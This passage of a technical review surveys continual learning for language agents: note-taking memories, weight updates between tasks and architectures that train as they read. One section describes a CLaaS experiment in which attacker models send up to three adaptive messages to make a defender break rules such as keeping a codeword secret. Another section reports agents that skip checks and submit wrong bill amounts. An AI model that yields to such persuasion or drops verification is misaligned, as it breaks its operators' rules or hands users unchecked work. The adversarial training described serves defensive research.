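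With this help GPT-5-mini answered 54.1 per cent of the questions, compared with 40.4 per cent of the 47 it attempted alone. But the help included a stronger model watching it as well as a memory, so the difference doesn't measure what the memory contributed. The success rate with help also stayed roughly flat, at 52.0 per cent in the first 25 questions, 57.1 in the next 35 and 52.6 in the last 38, while the number of tokens per question fell from 100,810 to 67,002.

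Jaglan and Barnes take this fall as evidence of learning. But they compare each stage with a single average for the student working alone, so the later questions may simply have needed fewer tokens. The comparison also depends on the baseline, since their lone student used 141,660 tokens per question, while the benchmark's official run of the same model used 61,562, fewer than ATLAS did.

In a second test, Jaglan and Barnes removed the teacher, froze the memory, and gave its pamphlets to GPT-5-mini for a different attack. The model answered 41 of 100 questions correctly, compared with 28 in the official run. This is better evidence that stored advice can help with new problems, although part of the 13-point difference may come from their own set-up, in which the lone student had already beaten the official run by nearly seven points on the first attack.

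### An exam without a memory-free comparison

*Continual Learning Exam* covers a wider range of work, with 120 tasks from 89 professional roles. Each task has five levels, and an agent must pass one to reach the next. In an example from chip design, the agent lists the bug fixes missing from an old processor core, diagnoses one bug, adapts the fix, gets the security architect's approval and writes notices for customers. The agent's notes carry over from level to level and from task to task.

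The exam tested 17 combinations of model and harness in two runs. In the first, agents had one attempt at each level. In the second, agents that failed a level were told which category of requirement they had missed and could try once more. The best combination, Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code, passed 42.2 per cent of the levels in the first run and 47.7 per cent in the second, and it completed 28 of the 120 tasks. The median improvement across combinations was 5.3 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 5 improved from 27.0 to 40.2 per cent, while one combination got slightly worse.

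That improvement combines the effects of feedback and a second attempt. It also doesn't show whether notes from one task helped with another, because the researchers didn't run the same agents with their memories reset, a comparison they acknowledge is needed to isolate retained knowledge. Harnesses made a large difference. With the same six models, the Hermes-Agent harness averaged 28.2 per cent in the second run and OpenClaw averaged 16.8, though harnesses affect much more than memory.

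The scores at each level cannot replace the missing comparison, because an agent's pass rate could fall even while it was learning. The average checklist grows from 19 items at level one to 37 at level five, and a submission must satisfy all of them. An agent with a 98 per cent chance of satisfying each item, independently of the others, would pass 68 per cent of first levels but only 48 per cent of fifth levels, with no change in its ability.

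The opposite error is also possible. Among agents that passed one level, the share that passed the next rose from 55 per cent at the first step to 80 per cent at the last, but by then only the tasks that suited the agent were left.

### How stored experience goes wrong

Memory hurt results the most in poker. Over 120 hands, Claude Sonnet 4.6 won about 115 big blinds (the standard forced bet) with a notepad and 317 with no memory. Its opponent switched between three fixed styles of play, so advice that suited one style could lose money against the next. The opponent alone can't account for the lower winnings, though, because the model did slightly better with its full history than with no memory.

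An agent can also overreact to its latest result. In the furniture series, one agent decided it had overestimated sales of a bed frame in New York, so it forecast flat sales of about 228 a year. A year later it decided it had underestimated them, and forecast growth of about 16 per cent a year, reaching 580. The scores that prompted these changes were 0.945 and 0.936, both close to the maximum, so the agent had treated ordinary error as evidence about the market.

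In another case, an agent had the right information but didn't use it. By the fifteenth round of the survival series, it had seen studies that measured family history and several other risk factors. The new study lacked those measurements, so the agent needed the earlier evidence to estimate survival for 28 groups of patients. It decided that the groups belonged to some other study and gave all 28 the same estimate. It scored 0.005 for the round, barely better than a flat guess.

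New experience can also displace old experience. In one of the systems tested in *CLaaS* (2026), a model defends itself against a series of attackers, and the harness adds feedback on each attempt to the model's instructions. Once the text exceeds 20,000 tokens, the harness deletes the oldest feedback. If each record took 400 tokens, the record of an attack would be deleted after 50 more, even if that attack was the most dangerous so far. Summarising the records instead also loses information. Tablan's team cite a study by Zahn and Chana in which compaction lost 60 per cent of the facts in an agent's context.

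A separate searchable store delays running out of space, but its contents get worse as it grows. *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) describes how outdated documents come to dominate search results and poor entries accumulate, and argues that memory systems need ways to remove material as well as add it. Soar's researchers had already reached a similar view about rules.

An agent may favour recent experience even when its full history is in context. Asawa and colleagues measured the gain on the first task after conditions changed, when only older experience could help, separately from the gain on the tasks that followed. Both ACE and GPT-5.4 with full history gained almost nothing on those first tasks. Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad carried over the most from older experience, though it adapted less well to new information. Full history may therefore outperform other methods partly because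 it suits tests in which the most recent tasks are the most relevant.

Useful lessons don't always last, either. In the banking experiment, after Mistral Large learned from corrections and solved a task, it solved the same task on the next attempt only 65 per cent of the time.

### Short series, clean feedback and related tasks

The longest series in *Continual Learning Bench* is 120 hands of poker, and the bug-fixing series covers only two repositories. Claude Opus 5 worked for 59 hours in the second run of the exam, but those hours were split among 120 separate tasks. None of these experiments tests an agent on hundreds of similar jobs in one workplace, where its records would outgrow the context window and its notes would have months to go out of date. The results for full history are the least likely to apply in that setting.

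Feedback was also better than most workplaces provide. The banking agents received a correct verdict after every conversation, whereas a real customer may complain weeks later, blame the wrong thing or say nothing. The survival series was the only one of the six in which agents never received their scores, and Asawa's team saw the least learning there. They attribute this to misleading correlations in the data, so the lack of feedback may not be the cause. Tablan's team didn't test unreliable feedback, which could fill a memory with confidently stated rules based on mistaken verdicts.

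Most of the tasks were chosen because earlier ones should help with later ones. *Continual Learning Bench* includes a series of tasks only if they share a pattern that an agent can discover, and all 98 of the original ATLAS questions concern one attack. Such tasks are reasonable for testing whether an agent can learn at all, but they don't show how much of an ordinary job has such patterns. The practical benefit of memory depends on that share as much as on the agent.

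### Which kinds of change notes can handle

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) sorts the changes an agent may face into four kinds. The agent may move to a new field of work. A particular fact may change while everything else stays the same. Conditions may drift slowly, as in a company's yearly financial reports. Or the agent's own actions may change its next situation, as when it edits a file it will need later. The study tested eight ways of updating Qwen3-8B, a small language model. Two of them, GEPA and ACE, change only the text the model reads.

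Notes worked best when the agent's own actions caused the change. An agent with an ACE playbook beat the same model without one on action chains of every length, although both succeeded less often on longer chains. Here the agent mostly needs to remember what it did and what happened, which is easy to write down.

GEPA and ACE did badly when the field of work changed. The model worked on tasks in using software tools, then in finance, then in biology. GEPA's rewritten instructions raised its accuracy in finance by almost 40 per cent, but nearly all of that gain disappeared once GEPA had revised the same instructions for biology. The results for ACE's playbook were similar. Avoiding changes to the weights therefore doesn't protect an agent from forgetting. This seems to have happened because one text had to serve every field but was revised using examples only from the latest one. An agent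 could keep a file for each field and load the relevant one, provided it could tell which field it was in.

Changed facts and slow drift are harder to judge. Replacing a fact in a notes file is simple if somebody notices that it has changed. If the repository agent's project replaced Redis with another database, editing one line would correct the fact itself, but the agent would also have to find every other note that depended on it. With drift, there may be no single fact to replace, and the agent has to work out which patterns from past years will continue. The study found that text-based methods fitted past examples closely but did much worse on future ones. It concludes that such methods are insufficient for most kinds of change, and that some of the learning has to happen in the weights.

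These limits may be partly due to the model's small size. In the banking experiment, corrections raised Claude Sonnet 5's success rate by 15 percentage points and that of the weaker Mistral Large by 11, which suggests that better models benefit more from their notes. But in *Continual Learning Bench*, Claude Opus 4.7, a newer model from a more powerful line than Sonnet 4.6, gained less from its full history (19.5 per cent) than Sonnet did (25.4 per cent).

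## Experiments that update a model's weights between tasks

A lesson stored in the weights takes up no room in the context, and the agent doesn't have to find or interpret it. Several research groups have tried to store lessons this way by training the agent briefly after each task or small batch of tasks. The training can damage what the model already knew, and it usually needs many attempts, whereas an agent can write a note after a single attempt.

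### From outcomes to new weights

In these experiments, the agent attempts a task, often several times, and a program scores each attempt. Based on the scores, a training method adjusts the model's weights, usually only those in an adapter, to make some outputs more likely and others less likely. The agent starts its next task with the updated weights, so each update builds on earlier ones.

GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a widely used form of reinforcement learning, compares attempts at the same task. Each attempt's advantage is its reward minus the mean reward of the group:

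$$A_i = r_i - \bar r$$

Suppose the repository agent makes 16 attempts to fix a bug, with a reward of 1 for a working fix and 0 for anything else. Four attempts succeed because they start Redis before running the tests. The mean reward is 0.25, so each success has an advantage of 0.75 and each failure an advantage of −0.25. The update makes the tokens of the successful attempts more likely and those of the failed attempts less likely, and it weights each success three times as heavily as each failure.

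The same advantage applies to everything the agent wrote during an attempt. If a successful attempt also listed the same directory twice, the update reinforces that too, and the agent may keep the habit for many more tasks. Training methods therefore limit how much one batch can change the model. Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, used a version of GRPO that stops adjusting a token's probability once it has risen by 28 per cent or fallen by 20 per cent.

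If all 16 attempts fail or all 16 succeed, each reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the weights don't change. An agent with a 5 per cent chance of success on each attempt fails all 16 about 44 per cent of the time, so it often learns nothing from the hardest tasks. Partial rewards, such as the fraction of tests passed, reduce this problem.

Self-distillation can learn from a failed attempt even if no attempt succeeds. The same model acts as both teacher and student. The teacher gets extra information, such as a correct answer or an error message, while the student gets only the task. Training moves the student's probabilities for each next token towards the teacher's. For example, if the error log for a failed fix mentions a refused connection to Redis, the teacher can infer what was missing, and the student can learn it from the teacher.

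### Why a new lesson can damage an old one

Catastrophic forgetting happens because a model uses the same weights for many tasks. Suppose a model has two inputs and computes $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, with both weights equal to 1. For an old task, the input is (1, 0) and the correct answer is 1, which the model gives. For a new task, the input is (1, 1) and the correct answer is 4, but the model gives 2. Ordinary training spreads the correction equally and raises both weights to 2. The model now gets the new task right, but its answer to the old one has changed from 1 to 2. Training only $w_2$ would have raised it to 3 and made both answers correct.

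Nobody can pick out the right weights by hand in a model with billions of them. *Continual Learning in Transition* describes two classical ways to automate the choice. One removes the part of each update that would interfere with earlier tasks, which in the tiny model leaves only the change to $w_2$. The other penalises changes to weights that earlier tasks depend on, as in elastic weight consolidation:

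$$L(w) = L_{\text{new}}(w) + \lambda \sum_i F_i \,(w_i - w_i^{\text{old}})^2$$

Here $L_{\text{new}}$ is the error on the new task, $F_i$ estimates how much the earlier tasks depend on weight $i$, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The old task never used $w_2$, so $F_2$ is zero and that weight can change without penalty.

Small adapters leave the main weights unchanged but limit how much the model can learn. *CLaaS* cites *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, a 2024 study by Biderman and colleagues. If one adapter is trained on a long series of tasks, later training can still overwrite what it learned earlier.

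Sparse updates change only a small part of the network, so they put less of what it learned earlier at risk. *CLaaS* cites evidence that reinforcement learning already tends to produce sparse updates. Replay mixes examples from earlier tasks into later training, so that training also corrects mistakes the model makes on those tasks. It requires a store of old examples or a model that can generate substitutes.

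An agent can also be limited by failing to learn a task, rather than by forgetting earlier ones. *Learning, Fast and Slow* (2026) trained a model on three tasks in turn and compared several forms of reinforcement learning, including one with replay, which drew 20 per cent of every batch from earlier tasks. Every method kept an accuracy of 44 to 46 per cent on HoVer, a fact-checking task, so replay had little forgetting to prevent. The methods differed because reinforcement learning stalled on another task. Rewriting the model's prompt once per task raised accuracy on that task to 34.2 per cent, and adapting the prompt continually alongside the weights raised it to 40.6 per cent.

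### Models that write their own training material

A single sentence such as "the tests need Redis" is poor training material. In SEAL, the method from *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025), the model writes better material by reading a passage and generating a "self-edit", usually a list of the passage's implications. For the sentence about Redis, the list might include "If Redis is not running, the tests will fail" and "Start Redis before testing a change". Training on the list updates an adapter, and the model then answers questions about the passage without seeing it.

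SEAL also uses reinforcement learning to teach the model to write better self-edits. For each of 50 passages, the model writes five candidates. The system trains a separate copy of the model on each candidate, tests the copies, and uses the candidate that produced the best copy as an example of a good self-edit. Zweiger's team ran two rounds of this with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, then tested the model on new passages.

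| Training material | Accuracy after training on one passage (%) | Accuracy after training on 200 passages together (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7 | 32.7 |
| The passage alone | 33.5 | 32.2 |
| Passage and implications by the untrained model | 39.7 | 41.0 |
| Passage and implications by GPT-4.1 | 46.3 | 39.4 |
| SEAL | 47.0 | 43.8 |

Training on the passage alone barely helped, so the gain came from restating the content in many forms. Training on SEAL's self-edits worked slightly better than training on material from GPT-4.1, a much larger model. In a second experiment, a smaller model chose its own training settings for visual puzzles, and 72.5 per cent of its choices led to a correct answer, compared with 20 per cent before it had learned to choose. That test covered only eight puzzles, which the researchers selected because training could solve them.

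To measure forgetting, Zweiger and colleagues gave the model a series of passages, updated it after each one and retested it on all the earlier ones. Accuracy on the earlier passages declined gradually as the updates accumulated, though the model didn't collapse. The experiment included no remedy for forgetting, so its result is a baseline. *STABLE* (2025) attributes the decline to SEAL accepting every edit. It adds a gate that tests each edit and rejects or scales down any that would do too much damage.

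SEAL also needs questions about every passage to judge whether an edit worked. Unlike a schoolbook passage, a developer's remark about Redis doesn't come with any. Zweiger et al. suggest the model could write its own questions while the passage is still in its context.

### Training on the model's own outputs

Ordinary fine-tuning has a model imitate text that somebody else wrote. The model has to adopt unfamiliar wording and reasoning along with the lesson, which changes it more than the lesson requires. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, use self-distillation to avoid this. The student writes an answer to a problem $x$ in its own words, and the teacher, which is nearly the same model but has also seen an expert's demonstration $c$, indicates which tokens it would have preferred. Training reduces the gap between them:

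$$L(\theta) = D_{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid x, c)\big)$$

The KL divergence on the right measures how differently the two assign probabilities to the same text. On a test of software tool use, the model solved 42 per cent of problems without a demonstration and all of them with one. The teacher's outputs also stayed close to the original model's, at a divergence of 0.68, while ordinary fine-tuning moved the model to 1.26, and a smaller change to the model reduces the risk of forgetting.

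Shenfeld's team trained one model on science questions, tool use and medical reasoning in turn. The model learned each skill and kept the earlier ones when trained with self-distillation, but with ordinary fine-tuning it began to lose each skill once training on the next started. The experiment covered only three skills, and the team reports that self-distillation does not fully prevent the loss of earlier abilities.

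The model also learned about natural disasters that occurred after its original training. With self-distillation, it got every detail right on 89 per cent of direct questions, compared with 80 per cent after ordinary fine-tuning. A frozen model that always received the correct article scored 91 per cent, so self-distillation offered no gain in accuracy for facts that a search can reliably find.

The method depends on how well the teacher uses the demonstration. It scored lower than ordinary fine-tuning in a model with 3 billion weights, but 4 points higher at 7 billion and 7 points higher at 14 billion. The student can also pick up odd habits, such as starting an answer with "Based on the text" when it was given no text.

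SDPO, the version in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026), learns from feedback such as error messages, so it doesn't need expert demonstrations. In that paper's tests on programming problems, it balanced new learning against forgetting better than GRPO did. *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (2026) describes near-seamless continual learning only as a claimed benefit of these methods. In *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning*, distillation accumulated knowledge steadily but had trouble replacing outdated facts, perhaps because it keeps the model close to its earlier version. Online reinforcement learning updated facts best, but it was sensitive to unreliable rewards.

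### Past attempts in context, new weights, or both

Mirtaheri and colleagues at Apple and UC San Diego compared weight updates with stored experience under the same conditions. They used Qwen3.5-9B, another small open-weight model, on 109 tasks in four environments. The agent had to fix 22 bugs in xarray, a Python library; complete 21 file-management tasks in AppWorld, a set of simulated apps; take 22 measurements in ScienceWorld, a text-based laboratory; and correct 44 faulty queries to a financial database from the BIRD benchmark.

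The study follows a test-then-train protocol. On each new task, the agent makes 16 attempts, and only these count towards its score. It then learns from them, makes another 16 attempts, learns again and moves on to the next task. The score therefore measures how much learning from earlier tasks helped the agent with a task it hadn't yet practised.

The agent either kept no past attempts in its context or kept full transcripts under one of four policies. Two of the policies admitted the best attempt from every round, even if it had failed, and two admitted only successes. When the allowance of about 76,000 tokens was full, the agent either dropped its oldest transcripts or stopped adding new ones, depending on the policy. The team combined each of these five context options with frozen weights, GRPO and SDPO, which gave 14 ways to adapt and one baseline with no adaptation. They ran all 15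 in each environment with five random task orders, for a total of 300 runs.

The table gives the percentage of successful attempts, with standard errors across the five orders. "Past successes" refers to the best context policy, which kept only successes and stopped adding them once the space was full.

| Weights | Context | xarray | AppWorld | ScienceWorld | BIRD | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
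| Frozen | Empty | 13.4 ± 1.0 | 57.7 ± 0.8 | 15.6 ± 0.7 | 28.5 ± 0.7 | 28.8 ± 0.4 |
| SDPO | Empty | 16.8 ± 0.8 | 44.8 ± 1.2 | 19.2 ± 0.6 | 27.8 ± 0.6 | 27.1 ± 0.3 |
| GRPO | Empty | 21.8 ± 1.3 | 61.3 ± 1.3 | 31.8 ± 1.6 | 33.1 ± 1.1 | 37.0 ± 0.7 |
| Frozen | Past successes | 33.4 ± 0.6 | 78.2 ± 3.4 | 53.2 ± 1.8 | 32.7 ± 1.5 | 49.4 ± 1.0 |
| SDPO | Past successes | 35.2 ± 1.4 | 76.8 ± 1.5 | 50.2 ± 4.3 | 30.6 ± 0.8 | 48.2 ± 1.6 |
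| GRPO | Past successes | 37.6 ± 1.4 | 74.5 ± 4.1 | 58.1 ± 1.2 | 36.3 ± 1.6 | 51.6 ± 1.3 |

Keeping past attempts in context raised mean success by 20.6 points, far more than changing the weights did. GRPO alone raised it by 8.2 points, but did so consistently, beating the baseline in 19 of 20 pairs of runs. SDPO alone made the agent slightly worse, mostly because of a 13-point drop in AppWorld.

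The case for combining GRPO with a context policy is weaker than the top score suggests. Adding GRPO to the best context policy raised the mean by 2.2 points, with standard errors of 1.0 and 1.3 on the two means. The changes in the five task orders were −0.6, 2.5, 0.4, 6.7 and 2.3 points, so one order accounted for more than half of the total. Adding GRPO also raised the mean for each of the other three context policies, by 1.1 to 6.3 points, which is better evidence. In two larger environments, tested with a single task order, the gains were 4.3 and 6.4 points.

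GRPO gained the most, 6.3 points, with a policy that included failed attempts and stopped adding transcripts when the space ran out, reaching 49.8 per cent. With the weights frozen, the same policy reached 49.4 per cent when it included only successes. Choosing better examples therefore helped almost as much as training the model.

Weight updates may matter more once the context is full. On xarray, the policy that let failures into the context ran out of space after about four tasks, and by the last task the context covered only three of the 21 earlier ones. After the context filled up, GRPO still scored 43.5 per cent, compared with 39.2 for the frozen model. Some of that advantage may have come from updates made before then.

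### Checks that the agents skipped

With transcripts of past attempts in context, the agents did not have to rediscover how an environment worked. In AppWorld, they almost stopped looking up documentation because their context already contained working commands. The agents also began to skip checks for information available only in the current task. In the BIRD environment, they increasingly submitted a corrected query without first running any query on the database.

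One AppWorld task was to split a $119 electricity bill among four people, which comes to $29.75 each. In one attempt, an agent with past attempts in context and frozen weights requested $31.25 from each roommate and submitted the task without checking. In another, an agent that had also been trained with GRPO requested the right amount and read the requests back before submitting. The GRPO agent succeeded in all 16 attempts and the frozen one in 10.

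Across the four environments, adding GRPO brought back some of these checks, and the agents still saved time on familiar lookups. Mirtaheri and colleagues attribute this to GRPO reinforcing whole successful attempts, including any checks they contain. SDPO's teacher already has a correct attempt or feedback in its context, so it may have little need to check anything, and the student may learn to skip checks too.

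The team don't claim that the checks caused the higher scores. In another BIRD task, the frozen agent without past attempts queried the database in all 16 attempts and failed each one. The grader required the rows in an order that the instructions hadn't specified and that no check of the database could have revealed.

On xarray tasks it had already practised, one of the trained agents succeeded 43.8 per cent of the time with both its adapter and its transcripts, 32.1 per cent with the adapter alone, and 23.6 per cent with the transcripts alone. The adapter and the transcripts therefore each held something the other lacked, though the agent may partly have memorised the tasks.

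Every method had favorable conditions. The agent could try each task at least 32 times in fresh copies of the environment, and a program scored each attempt when it ended, though its criteria were sometimes flawed. By contrast, a developer reports a bug once, so Patel's objection about work that nobody can replay applies directly to GRPO, and also to the context policies, which picked the best of 16 attempts.

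### A task where weight updates did better

The agents in *CLaaS* get only one attempt at each situation, which rules out GRPO because it compares several attempts at the same situation. An agent must follow a set of rules, such as keeping a codeword secret and writing in formal English, while another model tries to make it break one. The attacker can send up to three messages, adapting to feedback after each. Without training, the agent, Qwen3-8B, succeeded in 54.3 per cent of cases against a single message and 27.2 per cent against three.

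The experiment used 100 such scenarios in five sets of 20 and tested the defender on every set after each stage of training. Forgetting is the defender's best score on a set minus its final score on that set, averaged over the first four sets. For example, if its best score on a set were 80 per cent and its final score 74 per cent, forgetting on that set would be 6 points. PPO and REINFORCE++ are reinforcement learning methods that can learn from single attempts.

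| Method | Success on sets not yet seen (%) | Forgetting (points) | Final success on all sets (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | – | – | 27.2 |
| Feedback in context | 28.3 | 8.9 | 24.1 |
| REINFORCE++ | 37.0 | 8.3 | 43.9 |
| PPO | 37.6 | 5.4 | 49.0 |
| SDPO | 61.2 | 4.2 | 75.2 |

This reverses the Apple result. Context didn't help, and SDPO, which had lowered the average score in that study, performed by far the best. The two models are similar in size, so the difference probably comes from the task and the feedback.

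In the Apple study, much of what the agent had to learn was factual, such as where a function is or which command moves a file, and an agent can copy such facts from an old transcript. The defender has little to copy because its rules and the attacker's approach change with every scenario. The defender needs a general disposition to put its instructions ahead of a persuasive user, and training is better suited than a list of old attacks to instilling it.

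The contexts also differed in usefulness. Mirtaheri's team gave their agent nearly four times as much space for past experience as the defender had in *CLaaS*, and filled it with complete transcripts. Their best policy included only successful ones. The defender's 20,000 tokens held the attackers' messages with verdicts and feedback, but none of its own past replies. It might have learned more from its successful replies if it could have reread them.

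SDPO also received better feedback in this experiment. After every failure, the teacher received the same statement that the message had been an attack and that system instructions take absolute priority over user requests. This was close to the lesson the defender needed, and because it never changed, training could build it into the weights. In the Apple study, the feedback was usually a count of tests passed, which gives little information about how to improve.

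Reusing data also affected the results. The system keeps each attempt in a replay buffer and can train on it repeatedly, to get more from scarce experience. SDPO finished at 45.3 per cent when the system kept attempts for one update and at 75.2 per cent when it kept them for 50. REINFORCE++ improved as attempts were kept for up to 25 updates but collapsed at 50, because by then the old attempts no longer resembled what the model would do.

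### The time and experience one update needs

*CLaaS* and Zweiger and colleagues report how long their updates take, which allows a rough comparison with Soar's 50-millisecond decision cycle.

| Operation | Time | Decision cycles in that time |
|---|---|---|
| One decision in Soar, including any learning | 0.05 seconds | 1 |
| One training step in CLaaS | 5–10 seconds | 100–200 |
| Training on one SEAL self-edit and testing the result | 30–45 seconds | 600–900 |
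| One scenario in CLaaS, with up to three replies | 30–60 seconds | 600–1,200 |
| One round of teaching SEAL to write self-edits | About 6 hours | 432,000 |

Language agents are slow too. If a scenario uses all three replies, each exchange takes 10 to 20 seconds, so a training step takes no longer than one exchange. CLaaS also trains on a second processor while the agent keeps working, and loads the new adapter when it is ready. With a small model and enough hardware, computation alone wouldn't prevent frequent updates.

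The larger obstacle is the amount of experience each update needs. CLaaS waits until it has at least 32 stored replies, which takes at least 11 scenarios, or more than five minutes if they run one after another. In the Apple study, GRPO updates the weights after 16 attempts at a task. On xarray each attempt can last 40 turns, so the agent may take 640 turns before its weights change. Soar would store 640 episodes over the same number of decisions. According to Shenfeld and colleagues, self-distillation from demonstrations takes about 2.5 times as much computation as ordinary fine-tuning and four times as long. It also requires someone to supply the demonstrations.

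A company can fill a batch sooner by pooling sessions from many users, but these methods still have to wait for a result. The repository agent's fix earns a reward only after the tests have run, so no decision along the way can change the weights by itself. Soar can learn sooner because chunking stores a conclusion the agent has just reached, without waiting for feedback on it. A neural network could also avoid the wait if it learned from the text it was reading, where the next word is always available as feedback.

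## Models that change their own weights as they read

Language models learn during training by predicting the next word, and every text they read after release, such as an error log or source file, provides the same feedback. Several research groups have built models that use this feedback to update some of their weights as they read. These models are the closest that language models have come to learning on every decision cycle, though the changes usually disappear when the text ends.

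### One update, worked by hand

All of these designs use some version of one rule:

$$W_t = W_{t-1} - \eta\,\nabla \ell(W_{t-1}; x_t)$$

Here $W_{t-1}$ is the set of changeable weights before the model processes input $x_t$, and the loss $\ell$ measures how badly they predict something about that input. The gradient $\nabla\ell$ points in the direction that increases the loss fastest, so subtracting it, scaled by a small step size $\eta$, reduces the loss.

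In most of the designs, the weights learn to link a key to a value. The network computes both from the current token. Roughly, the key is a label for some information and the value is the information itself. Suppose the memory is a single weight $W$, the key $k$ and value $v$ are single numbers, and the loss is

$$\ell = \tfrac{1}{2}(Wk - v)^2$$

The gradient is then $(Wk - v)k$. Let $W$ start at 0, with $k = 1$, $v = 2$ and a step size of 0.5. The first gradient is −2, so $W$ rises to 1. If the same input comes again, the gradient is −1 and $W$ rises to 1.5. Each repetition halves the remaining error, so the memory gradually stores the input.

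If the next input has the same key but a value of 0, $W$ falls from 1.5 to 0.75, and the memory returns neither the earlier value nor 0. A real memory has many more weights, but similar keys can still interfere with each other.

### Layers that train on the text

In an ordinary language model, attention retrieves information from the context. It stores a key and a value for every token and compares each new token with all the earlier ones. This preserves nearly all the earlier information, but the computation per token grows with the length of the text.

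*Learning to (Learn at Test Time)* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2024) replaces attention with test-time-training layers. Each layer contains a small model whose weights serve as the memory, which stays the same size however long the text is. Before release, developers train the rest of the network in the usual way, including the parts that compute keys and values, so the network learns in advance what is worth storing.

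Updating after every token is slow, because each gradient depends on the result of the previous update. Sun's team instead computed gradients for 16 tokens at once, all from the weights at the end of the previous batch. This loses some accuracy. In the one-weight example, three copies of the same input in one batch would each add 1, taking $W$ to 3 instead of the correct 2. In a model with 125 million weights, cutting the batch from 2,048 tokens to 16 lowered perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 14.05 to 12.35. No other change to the design helped as much, but the hardware limited how small the batches could be.

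The team tested models with 125 million to 1.3 billion weights. The models' predictions kept improving as they read further, up to 32,000 tokens, as they do in models with ordinary attention. Mamba, a design with a fixed-size memory, stopped improving after 16,000 tokens.

Sun and colleagues also prove that ordinary attention can be described as a test-time-training layer whose learner keeps every example instead of adjusting weights. Attention therefore doesn't count as learning if learning means changing weights, although it does the same job as their weight-adjusting layers for the length of one text.

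### Titans

Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni (2025), in *Titans*, combine a memory of this kind with attention over a shorter stretch of text. They also add two terms to the update:

$$W_t = (1-\alpha_t)W_{t-1} + S_t, \qquad S_t = \beta_t S_{t-1} - \eta_t\,\nabla\ell(W_{t-1}; x_t)$$

$W$ again stands for the memory's weights, and the step size $\eta_t$ now varies by token. The gradient measures surprise, since it is large when the memory predicted the value badly. $S_t$ carries some of that surprise over to the next tokens, and $\beta_t$ sets how much. If "connection refused" is a surprising line in a log, the memory will also store more of the lines after it, where Redis may appear as the missing service.

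The other addition, $\alpha_t$, makes the memory forget. If it stayed at 0.01, the memory would keep 37 per cent of its contents after 100 tokens and almost nothing after 1,000. The network therefore sets $\alpha_t$ separately for each token, and can bring it close to zero when the old contents still matter. When the team removed parts of the model one at a time, removing forgetting hurt text prediction the most. It also cut accuracy on a long-text test from 92.7 to 85.6 per cent.

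The models had 170 to 760 million weights. The largest averaged 52.5 per cent on tests of language and common sense, compared with 48.6 per cent for ordinary attention. But another model, which combined short-range attention with a different fixed-size memory, scored 51.4 per cent. Much of the gain may therefore come from combining the two kinds of memory.

Behrouz and colleagues also report that Titans can handle more than 2 million tokens, and that it beat GPT-4 at combining facts scattered through long documents. However, *Titans Revisited* (2025), an independent reimplementation, says the original results were hard to reproduce because the Titans paper came without code and left several design choices open.

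### End-to-end test-time training

Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, replaced the separate task of linking keys to values with the model's ordinary training task, predicting the next token. About every 1,000 tokens, the model updates some of the weights in the last quarter of its layers. Attention reaches back about 8,000 tokens, so the model can still use recent text it hasn't yet trained on. Each block that changes also contains a second set of weights that stays fixed, to protect what the model learned before release.

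In a small trial, updating a finished model's weights as it read barely helped. The team therefore had the model update itself as it read during its original training, and adjusted its starting weights to reduce the errors it made along the way. With texts of 8,000 tokens, this training took 3.4 times as long as training a model with ordinary attention.

The models had 125 million to 3 billion weights. At every length up to 128,000 tokens, the largest predicted text slightly better than a model with ordinary attention, and it read the longest texts 2.7 times as fast. Some of the improvement in prediction appeared in the first 1,000 tokens, before the model had made any update, so the lower error is only partly evidence of memory. The team's explanation for this early improvement is that an ordinary model's weights must suit everything that might follow, while these models' weights only have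 to suit the next stretch of text.

The model did far worse at finding a passkey hidden in a long text. The last column of the table is calculated from the size of the attention window.

| Length of text (tokens) | Found with ordinary attention (%) | Found with end-to-end training (%) | Share of text within the attention window (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | 100 | 46 | 50 |
| 32,000 | 100 | 24 | 25 |
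| 64,000 | 100 | 13 | 12.5 |
| 128,000 | 99 | 6 | 6 |

The model found the passkey about as often as it would have with only its attention window for memory, so the weight updates seem to have kept nothing usable of it. Tandon and colleagues reply that their method compresses what it reads and leaves out details that look irrelevant, such as the passkey, which is designed to look that way. The discovery about Redis is more relevant to later text, so the model might retain it better. But it could still lose an exact port number or file name, which a notes file would keep.

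### Nested Learning and Hope

In an ordinary language model, attention responds to every token but retains nothing once the context is gone, while the other layers retain what they learned in training but never change afterwards. *Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) proposes a chain of blocks that update at different rates between these two extremes. For example, one block might change every 500 tokens, the next every 5,000 and a third every 50,000. When new text overwrites something in the fast block, a slower one may still hold it.

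Their model, Hope, combines this chain with a new version of Titans. The rules for computing keys, values and step sizes are fixed before release in the original Titans, but in Hope they also change as the model reads, so the model adjusts part of its own learning procedure.

Hope was trained in two sizes, with 760 million and 1.3 billion weights. The larger averaged 58.0 per cent on language and common-sense tests, compared with 53.4 for ordinary attention and 56.8 for Titans. Ordinary attention still scored highest on all six tests of recalling information from the context, where the widest gap was 67.3 to 41.9.

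The experiment closest to continual learning started with an already trained Llama 3 model. The team kept its attention, replaced its fixed layers with the chain of blocks, and trained it further on 15 billion tokens. The model then had to learn to translate two rare languages, Manchu and Kalamang, one after the other. When an ordinary model learned the languages in sequence from its context, it lost most of its gains. With three added levels of memory, the new model did nearly as well as an ordinary model that learned each language separately. This result is promising for resisting forgetting, but the sequence had only two languages.

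### How these updates compare with Soar's learning

| Design | What changes | When |
|---|---|---|
| Test-time-training layers | A small model inside each layer | In batches of 16 tokens |
| Titans | A separate memory network | As each stretch of text comes in |
| End-to-end training | Some weights in the last quarter of the layers | About every 1,000 tokens |
| Hope | A memory network and a chain of blocks | At several intervals |
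| Chunking in Soar | The set of rules, which gains one | When extra reasoning produces a result |

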